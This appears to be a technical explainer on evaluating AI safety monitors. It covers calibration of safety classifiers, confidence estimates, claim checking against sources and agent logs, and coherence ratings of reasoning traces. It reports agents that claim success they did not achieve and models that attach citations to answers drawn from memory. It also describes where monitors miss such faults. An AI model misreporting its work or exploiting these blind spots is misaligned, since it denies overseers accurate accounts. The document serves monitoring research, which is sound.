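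Correcting the useful rater's scores barely changes the comparison under the Brier score. The flagged responses now get 0.0089 and the others 0.00001, which are the true shares of unsafe responses in each group. Both raters have an ECE of zero, and the useful rater's Brier score is only 0.8% lower, even though the 1% of traffic it flags contains 90% of the unsafe responses. Its log loss is 37% lower. Log loss is therefore more informative than the Brier score for rare faults, provided the rater never gives a score of 0.

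A tester should report discrimination separately. One common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. The constant rater has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the useful rater has 0.945 both before and after the correction.

Checking the calibration of very low scores also takes many labels. If 1,000 responses each have a score of 0.0001 and the scores are correct, the expected number of faulty responses is 0.1, so the sample will probably contain none. If the true risk is ten times as high, there is still a 37% chance that the sample contains none.

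### Recalibrating the scores

An operator can often fix poor calibration without retraining the rater, by passing its scores through a formula fitted to labelled responses. Guo and colleagues compared several such methods and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the most effective.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, which is chosen to minimize log loss on the labelled responses. Scaling never changes a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that a single temperature reduced the ECE of Na's own safety classifier from 4.3% to 1.5%.

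However, a temperature can't correct for a wrong base rate, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can. It multiplies the logit by one fitted number, *a*, and adds another, *b*:

new logit = *a* × old logit + *b*

If a rater is calibrated on a test set where half the responses are unsafe, and the office assistant's traffic differs only in its base rate of 0.01%, the right values are *a* = 1 and *b* = −9.21. This is the same correction that earlier turned a probability of 90% into about 0.09%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) also uses a scale and a shift to correct an image classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

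Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equally large groups, ordered from lowest to highest score, contain 2%, 10%, 6% and 40% faulty cases. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a new score of 0.08. The others get 0.02 and 0.40. The method can correct distortions of any shape as long as the order is roughly right, but it needs more labelled data than a method that fits only one or two numbers. It can also give a score of exactly 0 to a group that happened to contain no faults.

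Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same method to draw reliability diagrams. The merged groups serve as the bins, so the tester doesn't have to choose how many to use. The diagrams also include bands that show how far a perfectly calibrated rater's curve could deviate from the diagonal by chance.

Whichever method the operator uses, they need fresh labels to test it. Replacing the three scores in the earlier table with 0.02, 0.20 and 0.60 makes the ECE on those 1,000 responses zero by construction, so this is not evidence that the new scores will be calibrated on the next 1,000.

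### When the traffic changes

These methods also assume that future responses will resemble the labelled ones. Suppose an operator has corrected a score of 0.40 to 0.20 because 20% of the responses at that score were faulty. Faulty responses then become half as common relative to sound ones, and nothing else changes. The odds that a response at this score is faulty fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, which is a rate of about 11%. The rater still ranks responses just as well, but the corrected score of 0.20 is now almost twice as high as it should be.

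Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that a temperature fitted on one dataset can transfer poorly to others. They tested nine safety classifiers on 12 datasets, fitting a temperature for each classifier on one small dataset of prompts and applying it to the other datasets. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 on a 100-point scale on the fitting dataset, but its average ECE over all seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5 to 26.3. MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE on responses, and applying its fitted temperature raised that average from 11.4 to 14.5.

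Calibration can also change when the operator replaces the model that writes the responses. Liu and colleagues grouped one dataset's responses to adversarial requests by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5 on text from Llama 2 and 49.4 on text from Solar. Each group held only part of the dataset, so chance may explain some of this difference, but the other classifiers' ECE also varied widely between groups. An operator who upgrades the office assistant's model should therefore recheck the rater's calibration, even if the rater itself hasn't changed.

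Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It runs the classifier on a meaningless input, such as a single space, to measure its bias towards either verdict, then divides the classifier's probabilities by those from the meaningless input. When the prompt was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while one version of Aegis-Guard gave it only 29.4%. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six classifiers, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1. On responses, it raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4 to 33.3.

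Risk scores sometimes still discriminate well after a change that makes them poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates models that estimate the probability that a safety classifier's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the best ECE was 0.206, which means that confidence differed from accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. AUROC remained high for all the models. An operator could still use such estimates to decide which verdicts to check first, but not to predict how many verdicts are wrong.

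In other cases, the ranking also gets worse. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tests a system that predicts safety from images. Its average AUROC fell from 0.944 under normal conditions to between 0.676 and 0.774 under changes such as darkness and blur. Standard recalibration reduced the ECE but became less effective under these changes. A formula that only rescales the scores can't repair the ranking. The paper's method also uses measures of how unusual the input is, so it can lower the system's confidence on unfamiliar images. It had the lowest calibration error in every test condition.

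### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Most safety classifiers are overconfident. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one set of prompts with 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, and it was still 14.4. Guo and colleagues suggest a cause that applies to neural networks in general. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce its log loss by raising its confidence, and so tends to raise it.

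A reader should check what the ECE refers to before comparing published figures. Liu et al. and Lek et al. both compare a classifier's confidence in its verdict with the share of correct verdicts, so a risk score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe". Errors in the risk scores can then cancel out. Suppose 100 responses have a risk score of 0.05 and 10 of them are unsafe, while another 100 have a risk score of 0.95 and all of them are unsafe. The classifier understates the risk by 0.05 in both groups. But 190 of its 200 verdicts are correct, which is 95%, the same as its confidence, so this version of the ECE is zero.

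Lek and colleagues compared 13 safety classifiers, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table shows six of them, with all values multiplied by 100:

| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 8.45 | 32.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51 | 9.84 | 47.37 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 10.37 | 47.86 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74 | 12.65 | 168.65 |
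| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 11.29 | 48.33 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.77 | 20.71 | 62.58 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures, and Granite Guardian 2B had the highest ECE of the 13 classifiers. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe texts best on average but came eighth in ECE, so an operator who chose a classifier only for how well it ranks texts would get poorly calibrated scores. Llama Guard 4's ECE was only about three points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but its log loss was more than three times as high, probably because it gave some wrong verdicts with extreme confidence, a problem that ECE can hide.

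The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Granite Guardian 2B had an ECE of 3.3 on one set of responses and 65.4 on a set of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. Without the harmless prompts, its average would be about 19. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets but ranked first overall because it did reasonably well on all of them. This consistency is useful in a rater for unknown traffic, although the comparison comes from the researchers who built LLaDA-Guard. None of these datasets has a base rate close to the office assistant's 0.01%, so even the best of these figures is little help in interpreting a score in that service.

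In the test by Huang and colleagues, ProbGuard, which estimates the risk of an unfinished response, had an average ECE of 0.037 over the nine combinations of models and prompt sets, against 0.131 for the next-best method. Its ECE in individual combinations ranged from 0.007 to 0.099. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine, but in one of them another method had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 against 0.099).

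ProbGuard's average Brier score of 0.029 is not comparable with LLaDA-Guard's 0.085, because the two are measured against different targets. Huang and colleagues compare each ProbGuard estimate with the share of sampled continuations that are unsafe, so an estimate of 0.5 has zero error if half of them are unsafe. Lek and colleagues compare each LLaDA-Guard score with a single label of 0 or 1, so a score of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, even if the true risk is exactly 50%.

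The targets also contain some sampling noise. Huang and colleagues compared targets from 16 continuations with targets from 128 and found a typical difference of 0.071, or a squared error of about 0.005. ProbGuard's Brier score for the same model and prompts was 0.014, so noise in the targets may account for about a third of it.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A risk score comes from a rater, whereas stated confidence comes from the monitored model itself, often in words such as "certain" or "probably". To check whether these words are calibrated, a tester has to assign each one a probability, and the ECE depends on that choice. If 90% of the answers the office assistant calls certain are right, the gap is 0.09 when the tester takes "certain" to mean 99% and 0.05 when the tester takes it to mean 95%.

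An operator can avoid this problem by asking the model for a number, such as the probability that its answer is correct. This works even if the operator rents the model and can see only its text output. However, the model generates the number the same way as any other text, and nothing in ordinary text generation makes the number match how often the model is right.

In another method, P(True), the operator gives the model the question with its proposed answer and prompts it to judge whether the answer is true. Software then reads the probability of the word "True", much as it reads a classifier's probability for "unsafe", so the operator needs access to token probabilities. Liu and colleagues report that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. P(True) still depends on the information available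 to the model, so if the dental agent checked its answer against the same 2016 note, it would probably give "True" a high probability.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods, but used them to estimate the risk that a response would turn out unsafe, not the chance that an answer was correct. Asking for a number gave an average ECE of 0.20, and P(True) gave 0.28. Both errors were much higher than ProbGuard's, but asking for a number did better than the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3, which averaged 0.32 without any training for this task.

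The results for asking also depended heavily on the model, with an average ECE of 0.09 for Gemma 2 and 0.27 for Llama 3. Several other methods also had much lower errors on Gemma 2, so a likely reason is that it gave fewer unsafe responses. A model that always states a low risk will look well calibrated when unsafe responses are rare.

### Agreement among repeated samples

An operator can also ignore what the model claims and ask it the same question several times. If the answers differ, the model is unsure. Simply comparing the texts would exaggerate the disagreement, because "seven years" and "a period of 7 years" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore starts by grouping the answers by meaning. Usually another language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and answers that do go into the same group. The formula then uses the share of samples in each group, *p*₁, *p*₂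 and so on:

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ × ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ × ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the office assistant answers the question about dental records ten times from memory. Seven answers say seven years, two say ten years and one says five years. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten samples, the highest possible entropy is 2.30 nats, which occurs when all ten answers have different meanings.

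If all ten answers are "seven years", the semantic entropy is zero even though all ten are wrong. This would probably happen in the dental example, because the agent finds the same outdated note every time it searches the folder. Repeated sampling can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it has a consistent false belief or a bad source.

Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so a tester can't calculate its ECE directly. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the split of 7, 2 and 1 (0.69 nats against 0.80), even though its most common answer has a smaller share (50% against 70%). That share is a better starting point for estimating how likely the most common answer is to be right, and isotonic regression can turn it into a calibrated probability.

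The grouping can also introduce errors. If the other model treats "seven years" and "ten years" as the same answer, the split becomes 9 to 1 and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. With only ten samples, an answer that the model gives with 5% probability will be missing from all of them about 60% of the time. For an agent, the operator has to sample before the agent acts, because an action such as deleting records can't be repeated ten times.

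### Reasoning models and training for calibration

Reasoning before a verdict does not necessarily make a rater's confidence more informative. Na examined a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it decides, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. This is probably because the written reasoning already contains the conclusion, so the verdict that follows is no longer in doubt. Temperature scaling can do little to improve such scores because they hardly distinguish easy cases from difficult ones.

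Sampling the reasoning again did not reveal much uncertainty either, as it changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. The same classifier had an F1 of about 79 out of 100 on text responses, so it made far more mistakes than the few changed verdicts would suggest. Most of its mistakes would probably reappear in every sample. The study is by a single researcher who proposes a competing classifier that does not write out its reasoning, and it covers only one family of reasoning classifiers.

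In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, two safety classifiers built to reason were also less well calibrated than Qwen3Guard, which gives its verdict directly. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and XGuard had average ECEs of 0.23 and 0.31, while Qwen3Guard averaged 0.19. These classifiers differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Part of the problem with stated confidence lies in how developers train reasoning models. A common method gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model calls its answer certain or a guess, so training gives it no reason to tell the two apart. A developer can change this by asking the model to state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracting the Brier term from the reward, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

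reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while claiming 70% gives 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. For any chance *p* of being right, stating exactly *p* gives the highest average reward, which is *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

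Log loss would not work as well in this formula. If stated confidence matched the chance of being right, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. Training could then push the model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. A penalty based on ECE alone would have a different flaw, because a model that is right 70% of the time could avoid the penalty by stating 70% confidence for every answer.

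This kind of reward needs questions whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. A model that is well calibrated on those may not be well calibrated on questions about dental records, for the same reason that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another.

*UniGuard* (2026) tests whether penalizing miscalibration during training makes a safety classifier's confidence transfer better to unfamiliar kinds of input, including records of agents' actions. The researchers trained a small classifier with and without the penalty. Each version classified a case if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise passed the case to a person or a stronger model. The researchers tuned each threshold on development data before testing on the unfamiliar inputs. The version without the penalty achieved a high F1 on the cases it classified, but it classified a much smaller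 share of cases than the other version. An operator who looked only at that F1 would not see how many cases the classifier had passed on.

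## Evidence ratings: checking claims against sources and records

An evidence rating compares a response with material the operator already has, such as the documents a model retrieved or the log of an agent's actions, so unlike a calibration check, it doesn't require questions with known answers. The rating is useful even when the model is given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a Vectara test in which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when they summarized a supplied document.

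### From a response to a supported share

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which Min and colleagues made popular in 2023 with a method called FActScore:

1. A language model splits the response into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. A search component finds passages that bear on each claim.
3. A checker, usually another language model, decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.
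4. Software reports the share of claims that have support.

evidence rating = supported claims / all claims

RAGAS, a toolkit from the same year, uses this share to rate answers from systems that retrieve documents before they write. Many checkers label claims only "supported" or "not supported". They therefore treat a claim that contradicts the source the same as one on a topic the source never mentions, even though a reviewer would usually want to see the contradiction first.

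The dental response contains three claims to check: the practice must keep records for seven years, the agent deleted 212 records, and those records were more than seven years old. "I am certain of this" describes the agent's confidence, so the splitter should leave it out. All three claims have support, so the share of supported claims is 3/3 = 1. Averaging the checker's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts could give the earlier rating of 0.95, for example from (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.91) / 3.

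Splitting text into claims is fairly reliable with current models. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 pieces of text (9%) from answers to veterinary questions. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning or a pronoun with no clear referent. Correcting the problems changed the scores of those 11 pieces by 0.07 on average. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

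A rare splitting error can still hide the fault the rater should find. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives an example in which the splitter rewrites a claim about a man's birth with the correct date. The checker then finds support for a claim the response never made, so the rating is too high.

The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text into claims. "Give 5 mg twice a day with food" can be one claim or three. If only the 5 mg is wrong, the sentence scores 0 as one claim and 2/3 as three. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that finer splitting improved verdicts when each small claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but could make no difference or make verdicts worse when the labels were noisy and the evidence was coarse.

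If the search misses the only relevant passage, a sound claim looks unsupported. Search errors can also make a false claim look supported. Suppose the dental practice's folder also contained a 2021 note with the ten-year period, but the search returned only the 2016 note. The checker would mark the seven-year claim as supported although the folder contradicts it. Long documents add to the problem. *Verify with Caution* (2025) describes checkers that can only read them in chunks, and if a claim combines facts from two distant paragraphs, neither chunk may fully support it.

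Partial support is the hardest case for the checker. Suppose the note gives seven years for adult patients, and the response leaves out "adult". A checker with two labels must mark this as either supported or unsupported. People disagree about such cases too. Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary students, graduates or practitioners judge each claim, and their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They were generally stricter than the models about what counts as support.

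### One wrong dose among ten claims

A veterinary clinic asks the office assistant to summarize a guideline on a painkiller for dogs. The summary contains ten claims. The guideline supports nine of them, but the tenth gives a dose of 1.0 mg per kilogram instead of 0.1. The evidence rating is 9/10 = 0.9, and it would be the same if the only error were the year of a cited study.

Kartáč and colleagues designed VetScore to separate these cases. A language model gives each claim a harm level *w* from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), based on what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The model judges this whether or not the claim has support. The weighted score is:

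weighted share = 1 − (sum of *w*^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of *w*^2.426 over all claims)

The researchers chose the exponent so that level 5 carries half the total weight when all five levels are equally common. A level 5 claim weighs 49.6, a level 4 claim 28.9 and a level 2 claim 5.4. They also calculate an absolute score, which is just the first sum and has no upper limit. The table shows what happens to the wrong dose, a level 5 claim, in three different summaries:

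| What is reported | With 9 supported claims at level 2 | With 9 supported claims at level 4 | With 29 supported claims at level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported share | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Weighted share | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Absolute score (high is bad) | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Worst claim | Level 5, unsupported | Level 5, unsupported | Level 5, unsupported |

Weighting makes the dose count for more, but an error in it still affects the score less when the other claims are also dangerous or the summary is longer. The absolute score and the worst claim don't have this weakness. Reviewers can also use the worst claim to see what to check, which they can't do with a total.

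The experiments on VetScore support the absolute score more than the weighted share. Kartáč and colleagues calculated both from experts' judgements of 4,986 claims and measured how closely the automated scores matched the resulting ranking of texts. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the rater, adding harm levels raised the correlation for the absolute score from 0.67 to 0.74. For the weighted share, it lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76. The experts rated only single claims, and the researchers' formula combined their ratings, so the results don't establish that vets would judge a whole answer this way. The experts also agreed less about harm (0.46) than about support.

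None of these scores covers omissions. If the summary leaves out a warning that the painkiller is dangerous for dogs with kidney disease, there is no claim to check, so the rating doesn't change.

### How often claim checkers are right

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 general language models and one specialized checker, MiniCheck, on 1,749 examples from 14 human-labelled benchmarks. About half of the examples were labelled "supported". The paper scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported". Without examples in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.0 out of 100 and MiniCheck scored 73.4.

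Some of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmarks. Two people reviewed each of 344 suspicious cases and found that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous, together about 16% of the full set. In some of the ambiguous cases the document was incomplete, for instance because it never gave a person's full name. Others depended on rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports "1000". After Seo and colleagues corrected or removed these examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 and MiniCheck scored 81.2, falling from second to fifth among the nine models ranked. The new scores may be a little too high, because people reviewed only cases where at least one of four models disagreed with the label, so an example that the label and all four models got wrong would have stayed in the set.

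More recent results come from LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with 29,320 claims in 11 datasets. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5% for GauntletScore, which has several models check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The best published single model scored almost the same.

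Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and keep its code and the names of its models secret. However, they fixed the system before the test, ran every test claim once and released its verdicts, so others can check the score. They also report the two rates separately, here for GauntletScore and for one of its models used alone:

| Checker and test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
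|---|---:|---:|
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Single model, average of 11 datasets | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| Single model, news summaries | 97.4% | 36.8% |

Like the summary with the wrong dose, the news summaries have several sentences and are mostly right apart from one detail. The single model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries and GauntletScore caught 33. Checking one sentence at a time explained about half of the cases that only GauntletScore got right. With so few unsupported summaries, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

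Checkers did worst on ExpertQA, a dataset of questions from experts in various fields. GauntletScore reached 60.0% there, and the six systems with the highest overall averages reached 59.0% to 60.6%, not far above guessing. Seo and colleagues found 14 ambiguous examples among the 100 they took from it, so the labels may explain part of the difficulty. Even so, an operator whose users ask specialist questions shouldn't expect 80%.

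These error rates limit how an operator can use the worst claim. If a checker accepts 81.9% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a response with ten supported claims has an 86% chance of having at least one rejected, and the operator would then see a false "worst claim". Reporting the worst claim only among those at harm level 4 or 5 reduces this problem, since most responses have few of them. The errors also lower the supported share, because the same ten claims would have an average rating of 0.82 instead of 1.

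### Support, truth and use of the source

A claim can be fully supported by its sources and still be wrong, like the seven-year period in the dental response. If the agent had instead written "ten years" from memory, it would have been right about the law, but the evidence rater would have marked the claim as contradicting the folder. Kartáč and colleagues told their experts to judge support regardless of whether a claim was correct. A high evidence rating is therefore only as reliable as the sources, so an operator who wants to know whether claims are true has to keep those sources current or check against better ones.

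A supported citation doesn't show that the model got its answer from the cited passage, because a model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. The same question of causal influence arises for the faithfulness of reasoning traces.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory but cite retrieved passages. They took answers containing a value, such as a year, that also appeared in the passages, replaced it with a false value in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that now gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory. Among the four largest models,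 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

The rate depended on how implausible the false value was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some models probably answered from memory because the edited passage looked wrong, so these figures don't directly measure how often models ignore ordinary sources.

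Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a support checker could distinguish the two kinds of answer. When it compared each claim with its cited passage, its AUROC was 0.53, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to the nature of support checking, but the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a better checker should have flagged many of those answers. Their argument is stronger for ordinary traffic, where memory and source usually agree. When they do, even a perfect support checker can't identify which one the model used.

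In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a different test, in which they copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the model again. In one case, a model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

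The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model almost never cited that passage for the same claim. These rates measure how often adding matching words moves a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models trained with rewards for correct answers after searching. None did clearly better, so training for correct answers alone does not seem to produce honest citations.

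If the dental practice corrects its note to ten years, an agent that uses the note will change its answer, but one that answers from memory will still say seven. The evidence rating would reveal the problem only after the correction. An operator can look for it earlier by changing the period in a copy of the folder and asking again, much as Abbas and colleagues did. This requires a second run for each question, and an agent's run has to take place where it can't delete real records.

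### When the evidence is a log of actions

An agent also makes claims about its own work, such as "I have deleted the 212 older records." The checker can test this claim by looking in the log for a deletion command and its result. Such checks matter because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

A log can also contain important decisions that the agent never mentions. The dental agent decided to treat a 2016 note as current law but didn't say so in its reply. Splitting the reply into claims will not reveal this decision, so a monitor has to start from the log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that look for decisions the user should confirm and point to the log entries where the agent made them.

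Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganizes the log before a language model reads it. Ordinary software does this in fixed steps:

1. It divides the log into entries. An entry is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result, and each keeps its original text, position and an identifier.
2. It groups entries into behaviours, which link something the user asked for to the agent's actions and its response.
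3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.

A language model then reads the reorganized log and writes a verification point, which states the decision, its practical effect and what the user should confirm. The model must cite one or two log entries by their identifiers, and software checks that these entries exist. For the dental response, the verification point could be: "The agent relied on a 2016 note for the legal period and permanently deleted 212 records. Please confirm that the period is still seven years." It would cite the entries for opening the note and deleting the records. The software doesn't check whether the cited entries are relevant, so a reviewer still has to read them.

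One demonstration by Sun and colleagues shows why a matching log entry may not be enough to confirm a claim. A coding agent had to confirm that its program could reach an outside service. It ran four checks, which all passed, and reported that verification had succeeded. A claim checker would have found support for this in the log, but the program had reused a stored response and made no live request. When the researchers gave the agent their review tools, it discovered this and told the user that the connection remained untested. The researchers picked five cases with known problems and ran each once with the tools and once without, so the demonstrations don't show how often the tools would raise a needless concern.

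The researchers' main test on action logs, FeedbackTrace, uses 100 real programming sessions from the SWE-chat collection in which the user objected to something the agent had done. *SWE-chat* (2026) counts corrections, rejections and reports of failure as objections. Sun and colleagues cut each log off before the objection and asked a monitor to find the decision that prompted it. Eight models cited at least one of the right entries in 34% to 55% of sessions with the original log. Every model did better with the reorganized log, and the range rose to 37% to 61%.

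The monitors did worse on longer logs. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the original logs to 42% in the longest third. Reorganizing the log raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. The monitors missed many decisions even though they received the complete log. In the other two tests, where they first had to choose which program files to read, they had also seen the relevant evidence in at least 69% of the failures that the researchers analysed.

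### Detection and false alarms on balanced sets

Every session in the main test contains a decision worth reporting, so a monitor can't raise an unnecessary alarm there. Sun and colleagues therefore built a second test with 50 sessions that needed a warning and 50 that did not. The monitors had to decide which was which:

| Monitor | Log | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
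| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reorganized | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Reorganized | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reorganized | 54% | 16% |

Luna had high recall, but it raised an alarm for nearly every session. GLM-5.3 improved most with the reorganized log, raising ten fewer false alarms and four more correct ones. The monitors did better on similar tests based on program files and their documentation, where they had recall of 76% to 88% and false-alarm rates of 12% to 58% with the reorganized evidence.

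Recall here counts only whether the monitor issued a warning. A warning about a harmless detail still counts even if the monitor missed the real problem, so the share of sessions with a useful warning may be lower than recall.

The small sets also leave the rates uncertain. GLM-5.3's 16% comes from 8 false alarms in 50 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 50 sessions could have a true rate of almost 6%, which for the office assistant would mean up to 58,000 false alarms a day. The base rate in real traffic can't be estimated from a balanced set, so the precision of the alarms is unknown.

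How the researchers chose the sessions may matter even more than how many they chose. All the sessions involve Python programming, where users often see quickly that something is broken. A session entered the first group only if the user noticed a problem and objected. The manager of the dental practice had no reason to object to the agent's reply, and might not discover the missing records for years. None of the FeedbackTrace sessions that need a warning are like this, so its recall figures may not apply to such cases.

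## Coherence ratings of reasoning traces

A coherence rating needs only the trace, not the sources or records that an evidence rating needs. Some operators prompt a language model to judge the whole trace at once, and others use a model trained to score it step by step.

### One verdict on the whole trace

Galileo's *Reasoning Coherence* documents a commercial metric in which a prompted language model gives a reasoning trace a yes-or-no rating. The rating is 1 if the steps are consistent and the conclusion follows from them, and 0 if the trace contains contradictions, circular logic or unexplained reversals. A reversal doesn't count against the trace if the monitored model explicitly withdraws the earlier step and gives a reason. Splunk's *Reasoning Coherence* uses the same definition.

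The verdict covers tool choice as well as logic. The rater should also give 0 if the model searches the web for common knowledge or when a more specialized tool is clearly better suited. A low average can therefore result from contradictory reasoning or poor tool choice, and the operator has to read the rater's explanations to find out which.

The rater also sees only one call to the model at a time, not an agent's whole run. If the office assistant decides in one call to keep records for ten years, then deletes them under a seven-year rule in the next, each call may be coherent by itself.

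Galileo can request several verdicts on the same trace and convert them into a score from 0 to 100. This score reflects the rater's confidence, not the share of the trace that is coherent. If the score is the percentage of positive verdicts, three verdicts can only give 0, 33, 67 or 100, and a 67 means that one of the three was negative.

Galileo compared the metric with experts' labels on its own data. With GPT-4.1 as the rater, the metric flagged 79% of the incoherent traces and 3.5% of the coherent ones. The published precision figures imply that about half of the test traces were incoherent. If only 1% of the office assistant's traces are incoherent, the same rater would flag 7,900 incoherent traces and 34,650 coherent ones a day, so about 19% of its flags would be correct.

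Galileo also instructs the rater not to penalize empty or missing reasoning summaries. This makes sense for a measure of coherence, because a missing summary contains no contradiction, but it means that a response with no trace can pass. An operator can avoid this by counting such responses separately as "not scored".

### A score for each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score the steps of a trace. The name comes from the use of these scores as rewards in training other models. Much of the research on process reward models uses mathematics problems, where it is relatively easy to check whether a step is right.

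*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Each step is labelled 0 if the trace contains no error up to that point and 1 if it does, so every step after the first error is also labelled 1. The process reward model estimates the probability that the label is 1. A score of 0.30 after the fourth step means an estimated 30% chance that the first four steps contain an error. Some other papers use the opposite scale, on which a higher score means the trace is more likely to be correct so far.

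Each score covers all the steps before it, so the last score applies to the whole trace. Lightman and colleagues scored steps separately and multiplied the scores, but the operator doesn't have to do that here.

Under this definition, a false premise counts as an error even if it fits with everything else in the trace. A process reward model could therefore mark the false premise "the legal period is seven years" as an error, but only if it learned the correct period in training. The same premise would not lower a coherence rating.

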